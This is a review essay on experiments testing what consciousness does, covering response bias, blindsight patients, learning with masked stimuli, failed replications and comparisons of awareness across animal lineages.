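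The researchers then had a program work out from brain recordings whether a square had appeared. The program did better on the trials where people had been cautious, but only when the researchers had sorted the trials into "seen" and "unseen". The apparent strength of conscious or unconscious processing in the brain therefore depended partly on which mistakes cost money.

The threat of a fine may have changed what people saw as well as what they said, though most specialists doubt this. Fahrenfort and colleagues cite a survey at a consciousness conference in which about two thirds of respondents thought that shifts caused by payoffs don't change conscious perception.

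Some researchers hope to avoid the problem with a finer scale, on which people rate their experience as absent, weak, almost clear or clear. *Reappraising intuitions about consciousness* cites studies in which apparently unconscious perception disappeared when people could report faint experiences this way. But people still have to decide what counts as faint. When Fahrenfort and colleagues repeated their experiment with such a scale and told participants to answer according to their experience, the threshold still shifted, from −0.59 to 0.60.

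### Asking people or testing them

Researchers disagree about which measure of awareness to trust. As *Normal observers show no evidence for blindsight in facial emotion perception* explains, some accept a subjective threshold, which counts people as unaware of a picture if they say they are unaware of it. Others insist on an objective threshold, which counts people as unaware only if they cannot tell one picture from another better than chance (a d′ of zero).

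The objective measure doesn't depend on how sure people must be before they say they saw something, but it treats the ability to discriminate stimuli as if it were experience. A phone can recognise its owner's face, yet few people think it sees anything. Someone who is hallucinating has a vivid experience with no stimulus to discriminate. Morales and colleagues therefore argue for subjective reports, since experience is what we want to know about.

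A person who performs at chance is probably unaware of the picture, but it is hard to establish that anyone is at chance, because a short test can easily miss a little knowledge. *Regressive research* (Shanks, 2016) gives an example from a task where people search for a letter T among Ls. Some of the arrangements repeat, and people come to find the T faster in those, apparently without recognising them. Shanks and two colleagues combined 67 experiments whose awareness tests had found nothing statistically significant. Together, the tests showed a small but clear degree of awareness, which each test had, on average, only about a one in five chance of detecting.

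The two kinds of measure often roughly agree. *Subjective and objective measures of visual awareness converge* describes an experiment in which people named shapes shown for between 16 and 192 milliseconds and rated their awareness of them. Accuracy and awareness ratings both rose when the shapes were shown for longer, but the ratings lagged behind accuracy. The lag could reflect unconscious vision or caution about reporting awareness. Megan Peters and Hakwan Lau tried to remove the effect of caution by showing a tilted pattern in only one of two intervals. People judged the tilt in both intervals, then bet on their answers. According to *The Relation Between Subjective and Objective Measures of Visual Awareness*, the thresholds for the two measures were then similar, and there was no sign that people could judge the tilt without being aware of the pattern.

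### Choosing the people who failed the test

When a group as a whole shows some awareness, researchers often look only at the members who showed none, but those members' scores are misleadingly low.

Suppose a group averages 60 percent on a test where guessing gives 50, and the test has a reliability of 0.5. This means that half of the variation in scores comes from real differences between people, and the other half is luck. The best estimate of a person's true score lies between their own score and the group's average:

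true score = average + reliability × (own score − average)

For someone who scored 50, this gives 60 + 0.5 × (50 − 60) = 55. Some people in this subgroup really know nothing, but others know something but scored low by chance, so on average the subgroup has some awareness. Statisticians call this regression to the mean, and it also explains why the children of very tall parents tend to be a little shorter than their parents.

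Shanks simulated 200 people to show how misleading this can be. Each simulated person had a single store of knowledge, which determined both how much faster they responded and how well they did on the awareness test, with some random error in each. None of them had any unconscious knowledge. Yet those who scored zero or below on awareness still responded 64 milliseconds faster, compared with 101 for the whole group. A researcher who didn't know how the data were produced might have taken this as evidence of unconscious knowledge.

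The same thing happens with real people. Shanks reanalyzed an experiment in which 40 people searched for the T, then guessed where it belonged in arrangements with the T removed. Random guessing would be right 25 percent of the time. On the first half of this test, 14 people scored 25 percent or less, though they had been 116 milliseconds faster at finding the T in repeated arrangements. On the second half, the same 14 scored 8 percentage points higher on average. Scores on the two halves correlated at only 0.37, so the test was not reliable enough to identify anyone as unaware.

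Sorting trials into "seen" and "unseen" creates the same problem, because some of the "unseen" reports are errors. Shanks recommends using one test to choose the participants and a separate one to estimate their awareness. Another solution is to avoid selecting participants or trials. In the 1890s, Boris Sidis placed people so far from a card that they said they saw only a blurred spot on every trial, yet they guessed the letter or number on it much better than chance. Regression to the mean cannot explain that result, although the participants may have been cautious about what they called seeing.

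This argument shows only that a low score on one unreliable test is poor evidence about whether someone was aware of what they learned. It doesn't show that the 14 people had learned consciously, because the first half of the test would have looked the same if some of them had been unaware.

### Matching performance

Morales and colleagues recommend comparing conditions in which people perform equally well but report different amounts of awareness. If performance is equal, the visual system has probably processed the stimuli about equally well. Researchers can't equalize processing just by throwing out the wrong answers, because some of the remaining right answers on "unseen" trials will be lucky guesses.

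In *Relative blindsight in normal observers and the neural correlate of visual consciousness* (2006), Hakwan Lau and Richard Passingham described two conditions that seemed to differ in awareness but not in accuracy. They flashed a square or a diamond, followed by a mask that fitted around its edges. This kind of mask interferes most at intermediate delays, so a shorter and a longer delay can produce the same accuracy. People told squares from diamonds about equally well with delays of 33 and 100 milliseconds, but they more often said they had only guessed when the delay was 33 milliseconds.

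Brain scans showed more activity at the longer delay in only one area, the middle of the upper side of the prefrontal cortex. According to excerpts in *Brain correlates of visual consciousness* (Bownds, 2006), activity in the parietal cortex differed between right and wrong answers, but not between the two delays. Earlier studies had linked parietal activity to awareness, perhaps because their participants also performed better when they were aware.

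The delays may have changed more than awareness, though. In *Relative blindsight arises from a criterion confound in metacontrast masking*, Jannati and Di Lollo (2012) point out that at 33 milliseconds the shape and mask fuse into one image containing four small black triangles, from which people could work out the answer without seeing the shape itself. Jannati and Di Lollo reproduced the original result with 30 people. Then they gave 22 others a task with only one useful cue, a missing dot, and the difference in awareness disappeared. In a third experiment, they asked people whether they "think" they saw the target, instead of whether they "actually" saw it. Reports of seeing it rose markedly, while accuracy stayed the same.

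Balsdon and Azzopardi also repeated the experiment in *Absolute and relative blindsight* and found that the effect disappeared when they used measures that a person's bar cannot affect. The missing-dot task differed from the original experiment in other ways, so it may not be a perfect test of that experiment. But given these studies together, the two delays are weak evidence that awareness can change while vision stays the same.

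More generally, equal accuracy does not guarantee equal processing because signals can differ in strength and noise yet overlap to the same degree. Morales and colleagues describe a model in which left-tilted and right-tilted patterns produce signals that average −1 and +1, each with a standard deviation of 1. People answer "right" if the signal is above zero and feel confident if it is above 2 or below −2. They are correct 84 percent of the time and confident 16 percent of the time. If both the averages and the standard deviation double, accuracy stays at 84 percent because the signals overlap as much as before, but people using the same thresholds are now confident 52 percent of the time. Morales and colleagues accept that matching performance probably always creates a difference somewhere else.

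Matching also means that researchers can't use the original task to test whether awareness helps, because they have made people perform equally well on it, so they need to measure something else. In *Does perceptual confidence facilitate cognitive control?*, Koizumi, Maniscalco and Lau (2015) showed people two overlapping striped patterns, one tilted left and one right, and asked which was stronger. People's confidence depends mostly on the evidence for the answer they choose and much less on the evidence against it. Strengthening both patterns can therefore make people more confident but no more accurate.

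Among 24 students, the stronger patterns raised average confidence from 2.17 to 2.42 on a four-point scale, with no overall difference in d′. The students then had to press a key when the same patterns tilted one way and hold back when they tilted the other. They were no better at this with the patterns that made them more confident, though they were somewhat more likely to press. In another experiment, the tilt indicated which of two tasks people would do next, such as deciding whether a number was odd or even. Higher confidence didn't make them faster overall. Versions with moving dots gave similar results.

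These experiments come closer than any others here to directly testing whether more awareness of a result is useful, and they found no benefit for these two kinds of control. But confidence is not the same as experience, and a quarter of a point is a small change. In one of the dot experiments, confidence differed even less, at 2.44 against 2.40. To match accuracy with the dots, the researchers also had to leave out 5 of 19 people in one experiment and 8 of 22 in the other, so regression to the mean is again a concern. It probably did little harm here, because any remaining advantage in accuracy would have favoured the patterns that made people more confident, and those still brought no benefit. Confidence might also help with things the experiments didn't measure, such as deciding when to take a second look.

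### Giving people access to a process

Nobody in these experiments knew how their brain detected the tilt. The most direct way to test whether that kind of awareness adds much would be to give people access to a process they normally can't observe and see whether they do better.

Feedback training might let an experiment separate awareness from what comes with it. People can practise judging whether a series of tones is in time with their heartbeat, and learn after each answer whether they were right. They can also try to sense whether activity in part of their brain is high or low before a display shows them.

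Such a study would need several controls. After the training, the researchers would have to switch off the feedback and check that people could still sense the process, and sense it better than an observer could guess it. Otherwise people might only have learned to guess, as anyone can guess that a person's heart is beating fast after climbing the stairs. A comparison group would need equally long and convincing training, perhaps with feedback recorded from another person, because effort and the expectation of improving can themselves improve performance. The researchers would also have to check whether people had learned to change the process as well as notice it, since any benefit might come from the change rather than the awareness.

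The final measure should be a task that depends on the process, such as recognising faces after training on activity in a face area. Having people do a second task at the same time would show whether the new awareness took up capacity they needed for something else.

Training people to sense their heartbeat is easier, but it is a weaker test because a heartbeat is not a mental process. Training them with feedback from a brain scanner comes closer to testing awareness of a mental process, but the scanner measures the combined activity of a great many neurons. Someone who learns to sense that activity may just have learned to recognise a mood or a state of alertness that goes with it.

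*The Effect of Confidence Rating on a Primary Visual Task* found that people did better on a basic visual task when they rated their confidence. The benefit arose while they were getting used to the task and showed up in later trials. Rating their confidence gave them no information about how their visual systems worked, and it may have helped by improving how they managed their attention. Still, the result fits Beilock and Carr's finding that monitoring helped novice footballers but not skilled players using their better foot. A training study that tested people only after they had mastered a task could therefore miss an earlier benefit.

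### What no experiment of this kind can settle

Suppose researchers matched everything in two conditions, including the signal, the attention people paid to it, their memory of it and how they decided what to say. People would then give the same answer to "Did you see it?" in both, because the brain produces that answer by processing information. Any difference in awareness that shows up in people's reports therefore comes with some difference in processing. Some researchers infer awareness from other signs instead of asking for reports, but they still need reports at some point to learn what those signs mean.

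This is less of a problem for someone who thinks experience is a brain process, since experiments can help narrow down which process it is. But researchers can't remove the experience, leave all the processing in place and see what goes wrong. White would say that nothing would, and Fitch and colleagues would say that such a brain may be impossible. Both views are consistent with the results of every experiment described here.

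The experiments also provide little evidence about what was useful to our ancestors. In *From Subliminality, to the Unconscious Mind*, Tsikandilakis, Bali and colleagues (2026) argue that people never had to respond to masked pictures lasting a sixtieth of a second or less during their evolution, so it is odd to explain responses to them as an ancient survival mechanism. This is a fair criticism of some theories of unconscious threat detection, but it goes too far as a criticism of the method. A predator half hidden by leaves at dusk also gives a weak and interrupted signal, and responding to a flashed picture may draw on the same abilities.

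A bigger obstacle is that natural selection can act on advantages far too small for a training study with a few hundred volunteers to detect.

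## What have experiments found that people can and cannot do without awareness?

The simplest responses need no awareness. A review of what people can do unconsciously, by the research organisation Rethink Priorities, gives the example of a patient in a coma, whose leg may pull away if someone pinches it. This can happen because the circuit for the reflex runs through the spinal cord. Researchers agree much less about whether people can find things, learn what they predict, reason about them or choose between them without awareness.

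### Seeing after damage to the visual cortex

In the 1960s, the psychologist Larry Weiskrantz removed the primary visual cortex, at the back of the brain, from a monkey called Helen. A year later she seemed completely blind. Weiskrantz's student Nicholas Humphrey wondered why, since an older pathway from her eyes to the midbrain was intact, and frogs see using only that pathway.

In *Phenomenal consciousness*, Humphrey (2025) describes playing with Helen and giving her treats whenever she tried to use her eyes. Within hours she was reaching for pieces of apple. Seven years later she could run around an arena full of obstacles and pick peanuts off the floor. But when she was upset or frightened she stumbled about as if she were blind again, and Humphrey suspected that she doubted she could see.

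Weiskrantz then tested a man known as D.B., who could see nothing on his left after surgery on the right side of his visual cortex. D.B. protested, but agreed to guess about what he couldn't see. *Visual perception from the perspective of a representational, non-reductionistic, level-dependent account* describes the results. When D.B. tried to look at where a light had flashed, his eyes landed only roughly in the right place. He was much more accurate when he pointed with a finger, especially at larger lights. He could also tell horizontal lines from vertical ones well above chance, which surprised him. Weiskrantz called this ability blindsight.

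Blindsight is valuable evidence because the stimuli don't have to be weak. When people fail to use a masked picture, the reason may be that it was too brief or faint, but researchers can show a patient with blindsight a large, bright object for as long as they like.

### Humphrey's theory

D.B. did not regard his correct guesses as his own, and Humphrey built a theory on this. Humphrey separates perception, which is about the world (the apple is red), from sensation, which is about what is happening to oneself and how one feels about it (this red light stirs me up). On this view, D.B. had visual perception without visual sensation. Humphrey thinks sensation evolved in four steps:

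1. A simple animal reacted to whatever reached its surface, with one kind of wriggle for light and another for salt.
2. Its descendants needed a record of what was happening to them. They got one by monitoring the commands for their own reactions.
3. When it no longer paid to react outwardly, the commands went to a map of the body inside the brain instead of to the muscles.
4. This created a loop between motor and sensory areas in which activity could keep itself going. Natural selection then adjusted the loop until sensations had the rich quality they have for us.

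Humphrey admits that this sequence can be only partly right. He thinks the function of sensation is to give an animal a self to whom things matter, and that it later helped our ancestors imagine what others felt. On this view, someone who had only a blind version of every sense would have no sense of self.

D.B. is weak evidence for this. He may have disowned his guesses because he had no idea where they came from, as people do with lucky hunches. He also still saw normally on his right, and heard and felt normally, so we cannot infer from his case what would happen to someone who lost every kind of sensation.

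A later patient, T.N., makes the theory harder to assess. Two strokes destroyed his visual cortex on both sides. He told Humphrey that he had no visual sensations anywhere, yet he could walk through a room full of obstacles, recognise facial expressions and name the colours of objects. Unlike earlier patients, he commented on what was in front of him without being asked to guess. Humphrey concludes that T.N. had access to visual information without the experience of seeing, and now suspects the same of Helen. In the old films she stops at an obstacle, leans left and right, then goes left, as if she were choosing. Humphrey suggests that most patients don't notice their blindsight because the normal vision they still have on one side dominates.

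Block had argued that information reaches the systems for reasoning and report only by becoming conscious, and he knew of no patient with blindsight who had learned to say what was there without being prompted. T.N. seems to be such a patient. If he is right about his own experience, information can guide reports without visual experience, so experience must have some other function. T.N. also poses a difficulty for Humphrey's view that sensations make what we perceive our own, because he seems to treat what he perceives as his own although he says he has no sensations.

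### Blind, or very cautious?

T.N. may also have some faint experience that he doesn't call seeing. *The nature of blindsight* describes the view that blindsight is badly degraded conscious vision, which patients don't report because they set a high bar for saying they saw something. Some patients do better when researchers ask them to report being "aware" of a signal rather than "seeing" it.

Overgaard, Fehl and colleagues (2008), in *Seeing without Seeing?*, tested a patient, G.R., who showed the usual signs of blindsight in two experiments. A third suggested that G.R. had weak conscious vision. Mazzi, Bagattini and Savazzi (2016), in *Blind-Sight vs. Degraded-Sight*, had a patient, S.L., judge the orientation, colour, contrast and motion of things on her blind side. Her vision looked either unconscious or conscious but weak, depending on how they asked about her experience.

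Caution about answering "yes" does not seem to explain everything, though. Yoshida and Isa (2015), in *Signal detection analysis of blindsight in monkeys*, studied two monkeys with damage to the visual cortex on one side. The monkeys were more sensitive to identical lights when they had to look at where a light had appeared than when they had to indicate whether there had been a light at all. Caution can't produce this difference, because the measure of sensitivity does not depend on how readily the monkeys report a light. Weak vision alone does not produce it either, because the difference did not appear when faint lights were shown on the monkeys' good side.

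Defenders of the cautious-reporting view can also reply that the monkeys' threshold for answering yes may vary from trial to trial. This would make their yes-or-no answers erratic, and they would seem less sensitive in that task than they are. The comparison with the good side rules this out only if the threshold is equally steady on both sides. The monkeys also couldn't describe what they experienced. The best current interpretation is that patients differ, and that some of those who say they see nothing have a little conscious vision.

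### Learning across a gap

A puff of air to the eye makes people blink. If a tone regularly comes before the puff, they begin to blink at the tone. In delay conditioning, the tone is still sounding when the puff arrives. In trace conditioning, the tone ends half a second to a second before the puff.

Clark and Squire (1998), in *Classical Conditioning and Brain Systems*, gave delay and trace conditioning to healthy volunteers and to people with amnesia caused by damage around the hippocampus, then asked what they had noticed. Volunteers learned equally well in delay conditioning whether or not they had noticed how the tone and the puff were related, but only those who had noticed learned in trace conditioning, where a gap separates the two. The amnesic patients learned normally in delay conditioning but failed in trace conditioning. Clark and Squire concluded that learning across the gap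 requires conscious knowledge.

A follow-up, *Human Eyeblink Classical Conditioning*, tried to control awareness instead of only measuring it. The researchers told some people how the stimuli were related and gave others a demanding second task to stop them noticing. This is a better design, but the second task takes away attention as well as awareness, so we can't tell which of the two people need for conditioning.

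Other laboratories have mostly failed to find delay conditioning in people who were unaware of the relation between the tone and the puff of air. Lovibond's *The role of contingency awareness in single-cue human eyeblink conditioning* reports an experiment with 166 students who thought they were in a study of hearing. They heard spoken letters at different volumes, then a tone, and had to say which letter the tone matched. A puff followed the tone on 50 trials. To disguise the connection, the researchers added 25 puffs without a tone and 25 trials with neither. By their main criterion, about 69 percent of the students still worked it out.

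Those students showed stronger conditioning than the others, and this was equally true with and without a gap. The unaware students blinked slightly more at the tone than at other times, but this sign of learning disappeared when the researchers used a stricter definition of "unaware". Students also pressed a button when they expected a puff. The 79 whose presses showed when they had caught on blinked much more at the tone after that point.

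The results are a serious problem for the claim that delay conditioning is unrelated to awareness, but they don't establish that awareness produces the learning. A single process could produce both the blink and the expectation, which is close to what Lovibond proposes. Students could also have noticed the connection partly because they felt themselves blink.

The other half of Clark and Squire's claim, that trace conditioning requires awareness, also has exceptions. *Pain anticipation is a new behavioural sign of minimally conscious state* cites reports of trace conditioning during sleep and under anaesthesia. *Fishnition* cites reports of it with masked stimuli and in patients in a vegetative state. The evidence from patients is the least convincing, because some people who do not respond to anything turn out to be aware.

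### Learning from reward

Learning which of two actions brings a reward is more demanding than blinking automatically at a tone, because people have to connect what they saw, what they did and what happened next. Mathias Pessiglione and colleagues reported in *Subliminal Instrumental Conditioning Demonstrated in the Human Brain* (2008) that people could do this with masked symbols they could not tell apart. Mastropasqua and Turatto also found such learning in *Attention is necessary for subliminal instrumental conditioning* (2015), but only when people attended to the place where the hidden symbol appeared.

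Later attempts to repeat Pessiglione's experiment have failed to reproduce the learning. They include a preregistered replication, *Feasibility of unconscious instrumental conditioning* (Skora, Livermore and colleagues, 2020).

Skora, Scott and Jocham (2024), in *Stimulus awareness is necessary for both instrumental learning and instrumental responding*, tested whether people can use a masked symbol if they already know what it means. The 38 participants had to press a key for one symbol and hold back for another. They won a token for each correct choice and lost one for each wrong choice. In one condition, they learned with the symbols in plain view for 70 trials, then were shown the same symbols masked for another 70. In the other condition, a new pair of symbols was masked throughout.

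After each choice, people said whether the symbol was symmetrical and whether they had any confidence in that answer, even a hunch. The researchers discarded masked trials on which the answer was both correct and confident, and excluded people who had many such trials. They measured learning by d′, which is zero for someone whose choices have nothing to do with the symbols:

| Stage | Average d′ |
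|---|---|
| Learning, symbols in plain view | 2.90 |
| Same symbols, now masked | −0.26 (not reliably different from zero) |
| Learning, symbols masked | 0.03 |
| Same symbols, still masked | −0.05 |

Discarding trials in this way can create false evidence of unconscious learning through regression to the mean, but this isn't a concern here because the researchers found no learning. When people had no information to guide them, they tended to repeat whatever had just won them a token.

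People might still have learned something that their choices did not show. The heart slows more after bad news than after good, and this can begin before people know which choices are bad. But Skora, Livermore and colleagues (2022), in *Awareness is required for autonomic performance monitoring in instrumental learning*, found this difference between losses and wins only on trials where people had noticed the symbol.

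Habits seem a more promising case, since people often describe a habit as something they do without thinking. *Habitual control of instrumental behaviour requires conscious stimulus perception* (Höhmann, Jocham and Skora, 2025) trained people for 400 trials to take or pass up ice creams according to the symbol shown. The researchers then changed which ice creams were worth having. With visible symbols, the 75 people in the analysis made more mistakes when the new rule went against their training, which showed that they had formed a habit. With masked symbols, they performed at chance and showed no sign of following either the habit or the new rule.

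The masked symbols may have been too weak to have any effect. Skora and colleagues reply that people have learned simple associations between sights and sounds under similar masking, so it doesn't block all information. They also cite studies in which masked signals to stop made people slow down or abandon a movement. But those were separate experiments with different stimuli. A single experiment would be more convincing if it showed that a masked symbol affected some simpler response but failed to guide the choice.

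### Arithmetic

In 2012, Asael Sklar and colleagues reported that people could do sums they were unaware of seeing. They showed a sum such as 9 − 3 − 4 to one eye and a rapidly changing pattern to the other. The pattern can keep the sum out of awareness for a second or more. People then read a visible number aloud, and they were slightly faster when it was the answer, in this case 2. In the main experiment, this happened for subtraction but not for addition.

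If people can do sums without being aware of the numbers, then a task with several steps that have to happen in order does not require that awareness. But the evidence is fragile. The reported effect is that people read a number aloud a few hundredths of a second faster, and nobody has yet produced it reliably. When Pieter Moors and Guido Hesselmann reanalysed the data in 2018, taking into account that some numbers are quicker to read aloud than others, the evidence for the effect became weaker, and they found no good support for a difference between subtraction and addition. A direct replication by Andrew Karpinski and colleagues produced a different pattern from the original. Sklar and colleagues had also left out people who seemed to be aware of the sums, so regression to the mean may have put some partly aware people in the "unaware" group.

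### Can the unconscious do everything?

Ran Hassin, one of Sklar's co-authors, argued in 2013 that unconscious processes can perform every basic high-level function that conscious processes can, including pursuing goals and reasoning. Part of his argument, as Rethink Priorities summarises it, is that human awareness may have evolved recently, so we should expect the mind's functions to work without it.

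This argument has two weaknesses. Theorists disagree about whether consciousness is recent, and Andrews and Miller put its origin more than 500 million years ago. Even if it is recent, an old function can come to depend on a newer trait. Human digestion, for example, is far older than cooking, but people would now find it hard to live on raw food alone.

Hesselmann and Moors replied in 2015 that the evidence did not support such a broad claim. Some of the findings had failed to replicate, and others were too new for anyone to have tried. They also noticed that the meaning of "unconscious" had changed. In earlier research it meant that people were unaware of a stimulus, but in many later studies people saw the stimulus and were unaware only that it had influenced them. A shopper who sees four pairs of stockings but doesn't notice the effect of their position is unconscious only in the later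 sense, so we can't use her case to learn what people could do if they had not seen the stockings.

Hassin's claim is also only about what unconscious processes can do, not what they normally do. The psychologist Roy Baumeister compared such findings to showing that a thief can start a car without the keys. Rethink Priorities mentions a sleepwalker who drove a car and attacked a relative, but people are normally conscious when they drive.

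### Masked words in simple and complex decisions

Experiments that test different abilities usually hide their stimuli in different ways, so it is hard to tell whether one task failed because it was more complex or because its stimuli were weaker. Remiszewski, Łacny and colleagues (2026), in *Is it possible to make unconscious inferences?*, avoided this by masking words in the same way for three kinds of decision. Each of 40 people made 20 decisions of each kind:

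- In a simple decision, people read that they would learn whether Edward was clever or stupid. The masked word was one of the two, and they had to say whether a friend should hire him.
- In a medium decision, they read that Mary wanted to hire a physicist. The masked word said that John was a physicist or an accountant.
- In a complex decision, they read that Mary wanted someone with a science degree. The masked word was again "physicist" or "accountant", so they had to work out whether such a person would have one.

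The researchers adjusted the display time for each person, to about 32 milliseconds on average, until the person could hardly tell real words from invented ones. In a final test of this, people scored 51 percent, where guessing would give 50. They made simple decisions correctly 58 percent of the time, medium ones 54 percent and complex ones 52 percent. The results for simple and medium decisions were better than chance. The result for complex decisions was inconclusive, leaning slightly towards no effect.

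Occasional glimpses of the words probably don't explain why people scored 58 percent on the simple decisions. When the last word was clearly visible, they answered correctly 94 percent of the time, so to reach 58 percent by reading some words and guessing the rest, they would have had to read about 18 percent of them. Their score of 51 percent on the awareness test suggests they read only about 2 or 3 percent. However, the awareness test used different words, and the researchers did not ask about awareness after each decision.

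The medium decisions may not have required people to combine two pieces of information about meaning. The right answer was yes whenever the masked word was the same as one they had just read, and recognising a repeated word may be enough to get that right, without any thought about physicists. This shortcut was not available in the complex decisions.

The decline from simple to complex decisions is also less certain than it looks from the three percentages. There was moderate evidence that people did worse on complex decisions than on simple ones, but none that they did worse on complex decisions than on medium ones. A weak signal would probably produce a decline even if people were aware of it, because when a word barely registers, each further step gives the brain another chance to lose it. It would help to compare these results with results for words that were faint but visible, if people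 also got 58 percent of the simple decisions right with those words. If they then got more than 52 percent of the complex ones right, awareness would seem to make a difference, but if they declined just as much, the weak signal would be enough to explain the result.

### Choosing while distracted

In the experiments with hidden symbols, sums and words, researchers tried to keep people unaware of a stimulus. Tsikandilakis and colleagues distinguish this from studying what the mind does unconsciously with things people can see. The best-known research of that second kind is about difficult choices.

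Ap Dijksterhuis and colleagues reported in 2006 that people sometimes choose better when they don't think about the choice. Participants read facts about four imaginary cars. Three quarters of the facts about the best car were favorable, compared with one quarter for the worst. Some participants thought about the cars for four minutes, while others spent the time solving anagrams. With four facts about each car, those who deliberated did at least as well as those who were distracted. With twelve, most of the distracted participants picked the best car, but most of the deliberators did not. Dijksterhuis attributed this to unconscious thought, which can supposedly weigh many considerations at once, while conscious thought can handle only a few.

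Even if the effect were reliable, it could occur without unconscious thought. The distracted people could have formed an impression while reading and kept it. Those who deliberated might have started with the same impression and talked themselves out of it as they forgot some of the facts.

But the effect does not seem to be reliable. In 2015, Mark Nieuwenstein and colleagues repeated the experiment with 399 people, under the conditions supporters considered most favourable, and found no advantage for distraction. They also combined the earlier studies and found that the advantage appeared only in small ones, which are the most likely to produce a striking result by chance.

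Remiszewski and colleagues think their own results also count against unconscious thought. Those results are weaker evidence than the failed replication, because their participants never saw the crucial word, while Dijksterhuis's participants had read every fact about the cars.

Some evidence suggests that hidden words can influence choices in a simpler way. In a study described by Rethink Priorities, researchers briefly flashed the name of a brand of iced tea. Thirsty people became more likely to choose that brand, but people who were not thirsty were unaffected. The word seems to have influenced a choice that people already had a reason to make, which is much simpler than weighing up the options.

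### Which functions of consciousness gain support?

The experiments best support the idea that consciousness makes information available for flexible use. The evidence that people can use hidden stimuli is strongest when they have a simple response ready, and weakest when they must learn from rewards or draw an inference. The results are also consistent with Ginsburg and Jablonka's link between consciousness and open-ended learning. *In Search of the Origins of Consciousness*, a review of their 2019 book, found no convincing case of such learning from unseen stimuli, and the later failures with masked symbols fit that finding.

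The experiment on habits fits less well with the idea that people need awareness only for flexible behaviour, since a well-practised habit should then have run without it. Either awareness matters for more than flexibility, or the masked symbols were too weak to trigger even a simple response. If the symbols were too weak, the other failures would also be weaker evidence that people need awareness, because Skora's team used much the same method in all of them.

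Experiments with masked stop signals provide some evidence against Morsella's theory that consciousness is needed when two plans compete for the same muscles. When a masked signal makes people stop a movement they were about to make, it affects such a conflict without their being aware of the signal. Morsella could say that slowing down a prepared movement is too simple a conflict to count, but then he would need to explain which conflicts do.

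These experiments hardly test whether pleasure and pain help people learn. In Skora's studies the symbols were hidden, but participants could all see whether they had won or lost a token. To test the felt-value theory, researchers would have to hide the reward, or let people know they had won while removing the pleasure of winning.

Nieuwenstein's results also remove one reason to think that being aware of our deliberation harms difficult choices. Distracted people did not reliably choose better cars. If they had, following our own reasoning would have seemed a handicap, as watching our wrists can be in golf. The results are not evidence that awareness helps, because the people who deliberated did not clearly choose better either.

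## Can comparisons between species, or artificial agents, test these claims?

If awareness does something useful, abilities that depend on it should tend to occur in the same animals, because a lineage that had evolved awareness could go on to evolve any of them. Awareness should also have evolved more than once, in animals that faced similar problems. If awareness does nothing, we have no reason to expect either pattern.

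### Counting lineages

About 10,000 species of bird have beaks, and most of them fly. They count as only one case in testing whether flight requires a beak, because they inherited both traits from the same ancestors. Bats evolved flight separately and have no beak.

The independent cases are therefore lineages that evolved an ability separately, and there may be very few of them. Ginsburg and Jablonka connect consciousness with open-ended learning, which Fitch and colleagues report in all vertebrates, some arthropods (the group that includes insects, spiders and crabs) and cephalopods such as octopuses. Suppose this learning evolved exactly three times, and all three groups also have a second ability. If half of all lineages have the second ability for unrelated reasons, all three would have it by chance one time in eight. With ten lineages, that would happen about one time in a thousand.

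Lineages that lost an ability can provide more cases. Ginsburg and Jablonka think consciousness probably disappeared in some animals whose ancestors' brains shrank or vanished. If the abilities linked to consciousness disappeared together, that would fit the idea that they depend on it. But an animal whose brain shrinks is likely to lose many abilities at once, whether or not consciousness connects them. Two abilities may also occur together only because both need a large brain. Researchers would therefore have to compare lineages with similar brains, which reduces the number of cases further.

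### Open-ended learning

Jablonka and Ginsburg (2025), in *Consciousness*, call the ability they have in mind unlimited associative learning. An animal that has it can:

- learn to recognise new combinations of features, such as an apple's colour, shape, texture and smell, and tell them from similar combinations;
- learn that the same thing is good in one situation and bad in another;
- learn what a signal predicts even when the signal stops some time before the outcome;
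- build on what it has learned, for instance by learning that a sound predicts a smell that it already associates with food.

Jablonka and Ginsburg borrowed their method from Tibor Gánti, a chemist who studied the origin of life. Gánti listed eight capacities that most scientists expect of even the simplest living thing, such as metabolism, growth and reproduction. He then looked for one observable sign that all eight were present, and chose unlimited heredity, the capacity to form lineages that can vary in endless ways. Jablonka and Ginsburg made a similar list for the simplest form of consciousness, which includes perceiving an object as a whole, holding a perception over time, and distinguishing oneself from the world. They argue that an animal needs everything on the list to be capable of unlimited associative learning, and conclude that any species with this kind of learning is conscious.

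The argument works better for life than for consciousness. Few people would deny that something with all of Gánti's capacities was alive, but a sceptic can accept that an animal has everything on the second list and still ask whether it feels anything. Jablonka and Ginsburg admit some gap here, but reply that describing an animal that learns and evaluates in all these ways is as close as biology can come to describing a conscious one.

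The marker may also miss some conscious animals. Newborn babies cannot yet show unlimited associative learning, but Jablonka and Ginsburg count them as conscious because they are born with the kind of brain that evolved for it. Experiments by Skora and colleagues raise a more serious problem. People in these experiments could not learn even a simple link between a symbol and a reward unless they consciously saw the symbol. If that kind of learning requires awareness in every species, consciousness could be older and more widespread than unlimited associative learning.

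Jablonka and Ginsburg also look for effects of consciousness on other species. The giant prickly stick insect looks like an ant when young and like crumpled leaves as an adult. They argue that such detailed camouflage could evolve only because predators perceived whole patterns and ate the insects with poorer disguises. The camouflage is good evidence of what predators can distinguish, but weaker evidence that they have experiences. If a machine removed every insect its image-recognition software could identify, the insect population would also become harder to recognise over generations.

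### Abilities that switch off together

The philosopher Jonathan Birch wants to avoid relying on one marker or one complete theory. A theory based on adults who can report what they see, such as the global workspace theory, leaves open how much of the human system an animal could lack and still be conscious. Birch (2020), in *The search for invertebrate consciousness*, proposes starting from a more modest assumption, the facilitation hypothesis: other things being equal, perceiving something consciously, rather than unconsciously, makes it easier to use a cluster of cognitive abilities on it.

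Birch suggests three abilities that may belong to the cluster:

- Trace conditioning is learning across a gap, which only people who had noticed the connection managed in Clark and Squire's experiments.
- Rapid reversal learning is quickly learning that a signal now means the opposite of what it did. In one experiment, arrowheads predicted where a target would appear. Masked arrowheads still nudged people towards the side they pointed to, but only people who saw them adjusted within 100 trials when the relationship changed.
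- Cross-modal learning connects different senses, such as a smell and a sound. The evidence that awareness helps with this is mixed.

Even if a bee had all three abilities, a sceptic could say that bees do unconsciously what people do consciously. Birch therefore proposes to mask the stimulus, or distract the bee from it, and see which abilities disappear. If masking removes all three but leaves simpler kinds of learning intact, as the hypothesis predicts for humans, the bee probably has both conscious and unconscious perception. A bee can't report whether the mask worked, but Birch thinks this pattern would itself be evidence that it did. Researchers could then check whether the same abilities also occur together across lineages.

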